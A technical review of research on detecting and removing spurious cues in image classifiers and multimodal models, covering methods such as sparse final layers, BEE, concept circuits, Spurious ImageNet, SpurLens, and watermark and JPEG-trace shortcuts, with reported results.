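ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each image, and each of its 1,000 ImageNet classes gives a weight to every one of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features but trained a new last layer that uses only a few per class. To the prediction error they added a penalty on the weights β:

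$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right)$$

The last term pushes most of the weights to zero. It is the same kind of penalty that a sparse autoencoder applies to feature values. With about 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Reading the largest weights of the original layer wouldn't have worked as well. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted features of each class, the original layer's accuracy fell to 58.5%, and when they kept only the other features, it was still 55.2%. The sparse layer scored 69.8% with its top ten features and 10.8% with the rest, so its top ten are a fair summary of what it uses.

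They also tested whether people could understand the result. Annotators saw five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three images the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original, compared with 33% for guessing.

To find shortcuts, Wong and colleagues showed annotators images from two classes that strongly activate the same feature, and asked what the images had in common and whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Their answers pointed to a chain-link fence as a cue for "ballplayer" and water as a cue for "snorkel". Editing a fence or water into other photographs changed the sparse network's prediction to these classes, but changed the original network's prediction only in some cases. Researchers therefore have to check a shortcut found in the sparse layer again in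 the network that people use.

The annotators saw images from two classes because images from one class have too much in common. If fences appeared in every picture of a ballplayer and in no other class, there would be no second class with fences to compare, and the annotators couldn't tell a fence feature from a ballplayer feature. They couldn't find the shortcut from the pictures used to interpret the weights, even though the weights would contain it.

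### Comparing weights with words

BEE avoids this problem by using words instead of pictures to interpret the weights. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the method, which has been revised and renamed since it first appeared in 2024 as *WASP*. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which places a photograph of a forest near the word "forest" in its embedding space.

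BEE leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its image embeddings. Each class *k* has a weight vector *w<sub>k</sub>*, and the classifier's output for that class is the dot product of *w<sub>k</sub>* with the image's embedding. Training starts with *w<sub>k</sub>* equal to the embedding of the class name and moves it towards anything in the images that helps predict the class. Since CLIP embeds words in the same space as images, a researcher can take the dot product of *w<sub>k</sub>* with the embedding of a word. A high value suggests that what the word describes would raise the class output.

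To build the list of words, the developers use a captioning model to describe the training images and another program to extract short phrases from the captions. They then use a language model and WordNet to remove whatever belongs to the classes. For Waterbirds, "bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat". This step adds a judgment about what belongs to a class, which Lin and colleagues proved can't come from inputs and labels alone. It left 294 phrases for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet, where the developers filtered with WordNet alone.

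The score of phrase *c* for class *k* is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'}\, w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

where *M(c)* is the embedding of the phrase and the minimum is over all classes. Suppose "firefighter" has a dot product of 0.28 with "fire truck", 0.12 with "ambulance" and −0.03 with "hummingbird", the lowest of any class. Its score for "fire truck" is 0.31. If "outdoors" has dot products of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 with the same classes, and 0.18 is the lowest, its score for "fire truck" is only 0.02. "Firefighter" ranks far above "outdoors", which is similar to every class and so doesn't help to tell them apart.

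The table shows some of the highest-ranked phrases that the developers report for five classes.

| Class | Phrases and scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | swimming in the water (0.115), boat in the water (0.107), lifeguard (0.061) |
| Landbird | forest floor (0.056), bamboo forest floor (0.051), log (0.043) |
| Fire truck | firefighter spraying (0.342), firefighters (0.331), hydrant spraying (0.268) |
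| Bald eagle | osprey flying (0.289), row of American flags (0.265), emu standing (0.238) |
| Crossword | man reading a newspaper (0.290), crochet squares (0.283), checkerboard (0.238) |

The scores for the two bird classes are lower partly because the minimum is over two classes instead of 1,000. To decide how many phrases to keep, BEE plots the sorted scores, draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest, and cuts the list where the smoothed curve is furthest below the line.

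Some of these phrases are clearly not shortcuts. An osprey is a bird of prey that looks like a bald eagle, but the WordNet filter removes only broader and narrower terms, so it would remove "bird" and keep "osprey". Crochet squares and crosswords both have a grid pattern, and the same problem of visual likeness affects the contrast score. The developers say they didn't see class-related words get through at scale, but the published rankings contain several, including "kettle" at the top of the list for "coffeemaker".

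The minimum in the formula is also lenient. "Crochet blanket in a square" is on the "crossword" list with a score of 0.236, even though it scores 0.336 for "doormat". bit-ml's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, the developers' summary, instead subtracts the highest value among the other classes. The phrase would then score −0.10 or less for "crossword", and only phrases tied mainly to one class would rank highly. But this stricter formula would miss a cue that two classes share, such as a watermark on both brooms and safes.

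A high score also doesn't prove that training created the link. The score uses the final weights without subtracting the initial ones, and "firefighter" is presumably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space before any training. The developers reply that the cues found on ImageNet also lower the accuracy of networks trained without CLIP, which suggests the links come from the dataset.

### Do the named cues matter?

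BEE's developers compared it with three other methods. B2T looks for words that are common in captions of misclassified images, so it needs counterexamples. SpLiCE breaks image embeddings into words and finds those that are frequent in one class. Lg uses a language model to propose cues from captions.

In one test, CLIP classified images by comparing them with captions, without further training. The researchers added the named cues of both classes to the captions of each class, so "a photo of a waterbird in the forest" and "a photo of a landbird in the forest" were both options and differed only in the bird. When they gave each class only its own cues, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 16.7%, because the captions then paired each bird with its usual background.

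A second test removed all counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, from the training set but kept them in the test set. During training, a penalty pushed the classifier's weight vectors for all classes to be equally similar to each named cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both tests.

| Source of the cues | Captions, Waterbirds | Captions, CelebA | No counterexamples, Waterbirds | No counterexamples, CelebA |
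|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 72.8% | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| B2T | 48.1% | 72.8% | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 48.1% | 67.2% | – | – |
| Lg | 46.1% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Random phrases | – | – | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| BEE | 50.3% | 73.1% | 57.9% | 10.4% |

The best evidence for BEE is the Waterbirds result without counterexamples, since its lead in the caption test is small and the other methods had counterexamples available there. On Waterbirds, BEE's phrases reached 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for random phrases, which shows that BEE can identify cues that matter even when no training image contradicts them. A standard method that gives more weight to groups with high error reached only 38.9%, because there were no small groups left to upweight.

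On CelebA, the gain is within the variation between runs. BEE found the right cue, since it identified "man" and "hat" as cues for hair that isn't blond. But making the weights equally similar to the word "man" evidently didn't stop the classifier from using masculine features in the images. One possible reason is that CLIP places text and images in somewhat separate regions of its embedding space, so a word's embedding differs from that of a picture of the thing it names. The developers tried to correct for this gap in the caption test, but the results were slightly worse.

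### Firefighters and a peafowl

With a list of suspected cues, researchers can make the missing counterexamples. The developers used an image generator to produce 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firefighters but no fire truck, and checked them by hand. The CLIP-based classifier recognised the peafowl in 100% of pictures without firefighters but in only 5.3% of those with them. Shrimp and pasta, which BEE links to "American lobster", lowered the classifier's accuracy on pictures of Bernese mountain dogs from 99.8% to 10.6%.

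These drops reflect other effects as well as the shortcut. In the pictures of dogs with food, the share classified as the linked class rose from 0% to 37.2%, which accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy. ImageNet also has classes for tableware and food, such as "plate" and "carbonara", so in some of the other cases the classifier may have named something on the table. The link between firefighters and fire trucks has clearer support from a smaller test with another generator. The classifier was right on all 20 pictures of a peafowl alone, but it labeled half of the 20 pictures of a peafowl with a firefighter "fire truck" and got the rest right.

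The developers also ran the pictures through many standard ImageNet networks. The table shows the accuracy of some of them on the correct class.

| Network | Peafowl alone | With firefighters | Mountain dog alone | With shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, original training | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 100.0% | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
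| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| ViT-H/14, fully fine-tuned | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 86.4% |

AlexNet, a network from 2012, loses the most accuracy when firefighters appear, about 95 percentage points, while EfficientNetV2-S and ViT-H/14 lose less than two. ResNet-50's accuracy with firefighters depends strongly on how it was trained, even though the two versions tested learned the same ImageNet classes. These figures don't include how often each network answered "fire truck", and an older network might also do worse on any crowded picture. They support the idea that the dataset contains the shortcut, but not that every network trained on it relies on the shortcut equally.

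BEE can only find cues that appear in its captions and that CLIP's embeddings represent. A captioning model will rarely mention a faint watermark, and CLIP may discard fine pixel details. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need captions. It trains one linear classifier for a medical diagnosis and others for information such as the scanner model, all on the same embeddings, and measures how closely their weight vectors align. This works for cues that nobody can describe in a caption, but someone has to suspect the scanner and record which one took each image.

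### Concept circuits

BEE is applied only to a final linear layer. Chen and colleagues use the weights inside a vision transformer to trace how an early feature, such as graffiti, influences a later one, such as freight car. In each transformer layer, an attention step moves information between image patches, and a small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity of one layer, whereas a *cross-layer transcoder* learns to predict what the MLPs compute. It turns the input *x<sup>l</sup>* of the MLP in layer *l* into sparse features *z<sup>l</sup>*, then predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

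$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l} z^{l'}$$

The function φ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The matrices *W* are the same for every image once training is over, so Chen and colleagues can read from them how strongly one feature feeds into another. For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*, the edge weight is a dot product:

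$$w_{s\to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

Here *d<sub>s</sub>* is the sum of what *s* contributes to the layers between the two features, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the pattern that activates *t*. If *s* contributes (0.6, 0.2) in one layer and (0.3, 0.4) in the next, *d<sub>s</sub>* is (0.9, 0.6). If *e<sub>t</sub>* is (1, 0.5), the edge weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.

Because many features share the same neurons, two features can have a large edge weight by accident even if they are never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each edge weight by the share of cases in which both features are active:

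$$\hat{w}_{s\to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{s\to t}$$

They tested this correction on 50 ImageNet classes by setting the ten most important earlier features for each class to their average values. In CLIP, accuracy fell from 60% to 22% when they chose the features by corrected weight, to 48% when they used uncorrected weight, and to 50% when they used joint activity alone. It was 66% when they chose features at random. Choosing features by corrected weight also caused the largest drops in two other networks, though accuracy in DINO fell only from 76% to 62%.

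The rule for finding shortcuts and the correction can both work, even though the rule picks out features that have a high edge weight but are seldom active in the class, and the correction lowers the weight of such features. A made-up example shows how, using one joint-activity figure for simplicity.

| Feature feeding into "freight car" | Uncorrected weight | Both active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
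| Wheels | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Graffiti | 3.0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Accidental overlap | 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The correction removes the accidental overlap but leaves graffiti with a high weight. Because graffiti is also rare, it becomes a suspected shortcut. The correction would remove a much rarer cue along with the accidental overlap.

The rule also separates frequent features with high weight, which Chen and colleagues call causal, from frequent features with little weight, which they call non-discriminative. It flags two cues already known from earlier research, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. This shows that the rule can work, but two cases are too few to estimate how many of the other features it flags are real shortcuts. The transcoder also captures attention only indirectly, so the edge weights may miss cues that act mainly through information passed between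 patches.

### The Waterbirds ablation

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a known shortcut from a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, without using the discovery rule. They sorted training images by background and used gradients to find which features contributed to predictions on each set. Features important on both backgrounds should represent the bird, and those important on only one should represent the background. They set the second group to average values and measured accuracy on birds photographed over land.

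| Ablation | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97% | 56% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |

The improvement from 48% to 71% is the largest in the comparison, and the drop to 22% with random features shows that removing arbitrary active features doesn't help. SpLiCE reached 60% after a person chose land-related words to remove, whereas the circuit method needed only the background labels. But the results omit landbirds on water, another group where the cue and label disagree. An ablation that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would raise the last column and might lower accuracy on that group.

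This procedure also needs counterexamples. If every waterbird in the training images were on water, a feature for webbed feet would be important only on the water images, and the method would remove it along with the features for lakes and boats.

### Frequent in the class, or rare but heavily weighted?

ConceptScope flags a context concept that is unusually prominent in a class, while Chen and colleagues flag a heavily weighted feature that is seldom active on images of the class. The criteria are nearly opposite, but they rest on different assumptions about the images used to measure frequency. ConceptScope treats the images as the classifier's training data, so a prominent cue is one the classifier could learn to use. Chen and colleagues treat them as a fair sample of how the class looks in the world, so anything that belongs to the class should appear often.

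Suppose a network relies on sand to recognise turtles. The result of each rule then depends on the photographs.

| Photographs of turtles | Prominent in the class | Heavily weighted but rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on beaches, as in ImageNet | Flags sand | Treats sand as causal |
| Mostly taken under water by divers | Doesn't flag sand | Flags sand |

Each rule finds the shortcut on the kind of data it assumes, which is why Chen and colleagues add two other collections to ImageNet.

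A cue that is rare within a class can still help a classifier if most images with the cue belong to that class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,300 images each, and graffiti appears in 130 freight-car images and 30 images from all other classes combined. Only 10% of the freight-car images have graffiti, but 81% of the images with graffiti show a freight car. If sky appears in 70% of the freight-car images and 40% of the others, fewer than 0.2% of the images with sky show a freight car. Ranking cues by their frequency in the class would put sky far above graffiti, though graffiti is much better evidence for the label. The developers of BEE similarly criticize methods that count concepts, and add that a network may never learn a frequent cue if the class itself is easier to learn.

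The rule for rare features can wrongly flag part of an object as spurious. A turtle's pale underside is part of the turtle, but few photographs show it, so the rule will flag it if a network gives it a high weight. The rule also fails when the turtles always lie on sand, because it needs pictures of turtles without sand to establish that sand is rare. BEE can still list sand in that case, since it uses the meaning of the word "turtle" to determine what belongs to a turtle.

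## Which shortcuts have been found in models trained on everyday photographs?

In the broadest search by contrast score, Bykov and colleagues manually reviewed 1,000 pairs of DenseNet-161's class outputs in about three hours. They looked at ten top-activating images for each output and decided what linked the two classes.

| What linked the two classes | Share of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that appear together, or wrong labels | 32% | "plate" and "Dungeness crab" |
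| A shared background | 12.3% | "ski" and "snowmobile" |
| An unnatural shared factor | 2.6% | "carton" and "safe" |
| The rest, mainly real likeness | 53.1% | "geyser" and "volcano" |

In the examples Bykov and colleagues give for the last row, the two classes in each pair look alike. Geysers, volcanoes, steam locomotives and cannons all appear with smoke or steam. Menus, envelopes and book jackets have printed text, waffle irons and manhole covers have a grid, and mailboxes look like birdhouses. Bykov and colleagues count these similarities as natural, but some could still be shortcuts. For example, a network that recognized cannons only by their smoke would miss a cannon in a museum.

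The percentages are shares of pairs, and one cue can account for several pairs. The review linked six classes through watermarks, and six classes can form 15 pairs. The third row's 2.6% of 1,000 is 26 pairs, so a few cues could account for all of them. Bykov and colleagues also warn that a single factor seldom explains why two outputs behave alike.

### Objects that appear together

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. Cups, coffeepots, teapots and espresso makers often appear in the background of each other's pictures, so if the "cup" output rises on a picture labelled "coffeepot", the network may have recognised an actual cup. Other pairs look more like shortcuts. The top images for "Dungeness crab" show a cooked crab on a plate, and the review also linked bees with cardoons (a thistle-like flower) and hay with harvesters. One pair revealed a labelling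 error: "tiger cat" is meant to be a striped domestic cat but includes photographs of tigers.

The review doesn't establish whether an empty plate would make the network predict "Dungeness crab". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that trigger a class on their own, and they call these cues harmful.

They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Its last layer multiplies each of 2,048 features by a weight for the class and adds up the products. Let ψ(*x*) be the list of products for image *x*, and ψ̄ its average over the training images of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these lists, which finds the directions in which they vary most, each at right angles to the others. A component with direction *v* contributes

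$$\alpha_v(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)\; v\cdot(\psi(x)-\bar\psi)$$

to the logit. The contributions of all components add up to the logit, apart from a constant for the class.

Suppose there are only two features and ψ(*x*) − ψ̄ is (1, 2). A component with direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08, and one with direction (0.8, −0.6) contributes 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The sum, 3, is how far this image's logit is above the class average.

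For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variance. They generated an image for each component by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise the component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then looked at each component's generated image, the five training images with the highest contribution, and heatmaps for all six, and marked the component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, all five training images contained that same feature, and the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the object.

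The labelling took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours overall. The first labeller marked 337 components, and a second removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 233 classes. One of these, in the class "hummingbird", corresponds to a bird feeder. The feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the class's training images and partly visible in another 15%.

A component gives one number per image, so it is a unit, but Neuhaus and colleagues examined components one at a time without comparing them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes a similar search that used five single neurons per class. Its annotators judged 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and neuron to be spurious, across 357 classes. That count also includes cues too weak to trigger a class alone, so the higher number doesn't make it the better search. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top neurons of a class often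 respond to nearly the same pictures. For "hummingbird", the top five neurons did not pick out the feeder.

People can also find such cues without looking at units. *Clarify* (2024) reports 31 apparently new shortcuts in ImageNet, found using an interface for correcting a classifier in ordinary language. In every affected class, a standard network did worse on images without the cue. The pattern also held on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test images, so it isn't just an accident of the images in which the cues were found.

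### Photographs of the cue alone

To test their cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs of OpenImages for pictures that contain the cue but not the object. They found pictures of feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus leaves that four networks classified as "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", respectively. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still classified these pictures as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

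A cue that two classes share can cause errors even on ordinary test images. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks label many fountains "fireboat".

The researchers used these searches to build *Spurious ImageNet*, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the cue without the object. A network's score for a cue is the AUC for separating test images of the class from these photographs, using the probability the network assigns to the class. A score of 0.9 means that a photograph of a feeder gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a photograph of a hummingbird in 10% of comparisons. The table gives averages over the 100 cues.

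| Network | Pre-training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 | 0.884 |
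| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

ImageNet-21k is the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes come. It has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds. Pre-training on it helps, but cues for "flagpole" and "bookshop" still have a strong effect. Pre-training on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, doesn't help more than pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

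The scores are useful for comparing networks, but they don't estimate how often a feeder causes an error in ordinary use. Each photograph is in the set because at least two of four networks misclassified it. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, and the researchers used its components to choose which photographs to look at. This probably explains part of its low score. A high score doesn't rule out errors either. If every feeder gets a probability of 0.6 for "hummingbird" and every hummingbird gets 0.95, the score is a perfect 1, but the network still classifies every feeder as a hummingbird.

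*SpuFix*, the proposed remedy, removes the positive contribution of each spurious component from the logit. If the first component in the example above represents the feeder, SpuFix subtracts 3.08 and leaves the image 0.08 below the class average. To apply the fix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's weighted features that rises and falls most closely with the original component over the training images of the class. This requires no retraining or new labels.

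SpuFix raised the score of the robust ResNet-50 by 0.133 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the lost correct answers had been right for the wrong reason, such as pictures labelled "balance beam" in which the beam had been cropped out. On the other networks in the table, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the score rose by only 0.002 to 0.025, so most of the benefit doesn't transfer to networks of a different kind.

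### Backgrounds

In the DenseNet-161 review, snow linked "snowmobile", "ski" and "shovel", and mountains linked "alp", "marmot", "mountain bike" and "mountain tent". A bluish underwater scene linked "snorkel", "scuba diver", "coral reef" and "stingray", and savannah grass linked "zebra", "gazelle" and "bustard". In each group, the background was the only thing the top images had in common, which is good evidence that the outputs respond to it.

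That response can be spurious for one class in a pair but not the other. The output for "alp" should respond to mountains, since an alp is a mountain, but the output for "marmot" should respond to the animal. The contrast score is the same in both directions, so a person has to work out which of the two outputs uses the background as a shortcut.

Neuhaus and colleagues found background shortcuts with the same method they used to find feeders. Leaves alone can make a model predict "koala", even in a picture of a grasshopper. The supplement to the conference version, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), also reports twigs as a shortcut for "indigo bunting" and forest as one for "mountain bike".

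### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about images in text, so it has no fixed list of classes whose outputs could be compared. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for shortcuts in the answers. For each kind of object, they had GPT-4 suggest 32 things that often appear with it, then remove any that were part of the object or hard to detect. For each remaining suggestion, an object detector ranked a set of photographs by how clearly the suggested item was present. The researchers then asked each model, in three wordings, whether the object was in the photograph, and compared its answers for photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking.

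They did this once with photographs that contain the object and once with photographs that don't. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged across object types.

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
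| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

For example, Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When no hydrant was present, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was again a feeder.

The gaps are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers kept the cue with the largest gap for each kind of object, and luck helps some cues rank first. A comparison with random rankings indicates that luck doesn't fully explain the gaps. The photographs with and without the cue also show different objects, and a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons other than the cue. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, although Qwen3.5 came out that year.

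Naming the strongest cue in the prompt reduced Qwen2-VL's false "yes" answers in the presence of the cue from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also reduced the model's recognition of objects without the cue from 91.9% to 88.9%. The warning seems to have made "yes" less likely in general. Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the features of the image encoder, which processes the picture before the language model receives it. These classifiers had an average gap of about 6 percentage points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same dataset, so at least some of the bias is already in the encoder. Comparing the encoder's units might also reveal this bias, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't try it.

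SpurLens can test only the cues that GPT-4 suggests and its detector can find. This works for cues such as streets and feeders, but GPT-4 would be unlikely to suggest a watermark as a cue for the class "safe".

### People

Both new findings from the DenseNet-161 review involve people, for whom ImageNet has few classes. "Diaper" and "rocking chair" had a contrast score of 0.35, and the top images for both showed small children. The training images for "rocking chair" include many children sitting in the chair with no diaper visible. "Diaper" was also close in function to "crib", "cradle", "hamper", "band-aid", "bib" and "bath towel".

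To support the claim that the network uses children as evidence for "rocking chair", Bykov and colleagues pasted a picture of a child onto pictures of a chair, and the prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". This is better evidence than the similarity of the outputs because it tests the effect of changing the picture. But they show only a few examples, and the pasted child also covers part of the scene. Pasting in an adult or a dog of the same size would show whether the child matters or whether any figure in the chair has the same effect.

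The other finding links "reel" (a fishing reel) with the fish classes "coho" and "barracouta". Photographs of both often show anglers. When Bykov and colleagues gave the network a picture of an angler without a fish, it labeled the picture as a type of fish with high confidence. Earlier work had connected the fish class "tench" with human fingers, but here the fish label appeared even when no fingers were visible. Because the test used an unedited photograph and anglers usually stand beside water, it can't show whether the network responded to the angler or the water.

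In both cases, comparing units revealed the cue without anyone having to suspect children or anglers beforehand. This is the best argument in the review for the contrast score. The reviewers still had to recognise the cue in the top images, which is easy when the cue is a child and harder when it is less conspicuous.

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) found a related cue in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects described in words. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and looked at the 64 inputs that most activated each feature. One feature responded to hands and was often active when the model predicted a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was absent or unclear. They found the cue by interpreting this single unit, without comparing units. They say only that the model might rely on hands in some cases, and the feature's activity during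 these predictions can't establish more than that.

### Watermarks

The watermark is ImageNet's best-documented artefact, and researchers first found it with heatmaps. *Mark My Words* credits its discovery in the class "carton" to two earlier works. One, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), automatically groups the heatmaps of many images so that a person can look for artefacts in the groups. In the other, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that heatmaps for "carton" highlighted Chinese text in the middle of the picture. Heatmaps work well here because the watermark is compact and tends to be in the same place.

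The text names a carton factory or a person to contact there, so the photographs probably come from sellers' web pages. Many of the training images for "carton" have such a watermark, but none of the class's validation images do. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of images across all classes.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. Across the networks they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points overall but rose by an average of 26.7 points for "carton".

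| Network | Training data | Accuracy | With watermark | Change on "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 49.4% | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 67.2% | +34 points |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9% | 83.4% | +30 points |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | OpenAI's collection | 76.5% | 72.1% | +12 points |
| ViT-H/14 (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 77.9% | 74.3% | +16 points |

The two CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels, but LAION also contains cartons with watermarks, so collecting billions of images doesn't remove a correlation that exists on the web. The evidence for this shortcut is weaker for CLIP than for ResNet-50. The carton class has 50 validation images, so a gain of 12 percentage points is six images, and the average probability of "carton" over the whole dataset hardly changed.

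For ResNet-50, that probability rose by 7.6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so most of the errors must have gone to other classes. This may be partly because the watermark covers some of the object, but other classes also respond to watermarks.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues inserted text into photographs and found that the affected classes include "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all of the 20 networks they tested had class outputs sensitive to Chinese text. Their method compares the same unit's responses to two groups of images, and it requires someone to suspect watermarks beforehand.

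In the later review by contrast score, reviewers linked "safe", "scale", "apron", "backpack", "carton" and "swab" because their top images had watermarks. They didn't insert any text. This confirms that comparing units can draw a reviewer's attention to the artefact, but these reviewers already knew what to look for.

Bykov and colleagues also tested a simple precaution for people who build on a pretrained network. They froze DenseNet-161, removed the features most sensitive to Chinese text, and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, another collection of photographs. Removing 0.5% of the features clearly reduced the new class outputs' sensitivity to Chinese text, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

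Li and colleagues found that reducing one shortcut can strengthen another. For instance, training ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, which was meant to make it rely less on texture, increased the watermark's effect on "carton" from 40 to 52 points.

The watermark has since become a test case for other methods. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ten ImageNet classes and adds a particular watermark to each class's images during training, to make the models more sensitive to it. Because the experimenters planted this cue, the results can't be compared directly with those on ImageNet-W.

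### Camera and compression traces

Some cues are invisible to people. Saving a photograph as a JPEG slightly alters its pixels in a way that depends on the quality setting, and each camera leaves traces of its own. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that such traces influence which images an encoder represents as similar. A search for similar pictures may therefore favour those taken with the same type of camera.

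In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cause was a correlation between image settings and content in the training data, like the correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds. In LAION, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. JPEG settings are only weakly associated with class, with a Cramér's V (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k.

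To test whether the correlation causes the sensitivity, they assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They saved a chosen share of the class's training images with that setting and the rest with random settings. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data and measured two things.

One test of whether the network encodes the JPEG setting was whether a simple classifier could recover it from the network's features. When all images had random settings, the classifier did little better than chance. Its accuracy rose as a larger share of images had their class's own setting.

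The other measure tests whether the JPEG setting interferes with recognition. The researchers classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. In one condition, the test image had the same JPEG setting as the training images of its own class, and in the other, it had the same setting as the training images of all other classes. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions also grew as the correlation got stronger. With strong correlations, the network did worse on ordinary test images but better on test images saved the same way as the training images. Together, these results are strong evidence for a shortcut, because the researchers controlled the correlation and kept the photographs the same.

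The networks also became more sensitive to resizing, camera make and aperture, though only the JPEG settings had changed. They seem to learn to use fine pixel detail in general. In a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the JPEG setting is easiest to recover after the third of five blocks and harder after that. In a network trained with a strong correlation, it keeps getting easier to recover through the last block, so the network retains the information it needs for its decision.

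Blurring, recolouring and removing colour from training images made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to traces of both JPEG compression and the camera, and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with Li and colleagues' result that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others. The two results may be compatible, because compression and camera traces are both fine pixel detail, whereas a watermark and a texture are different kinds of cue.

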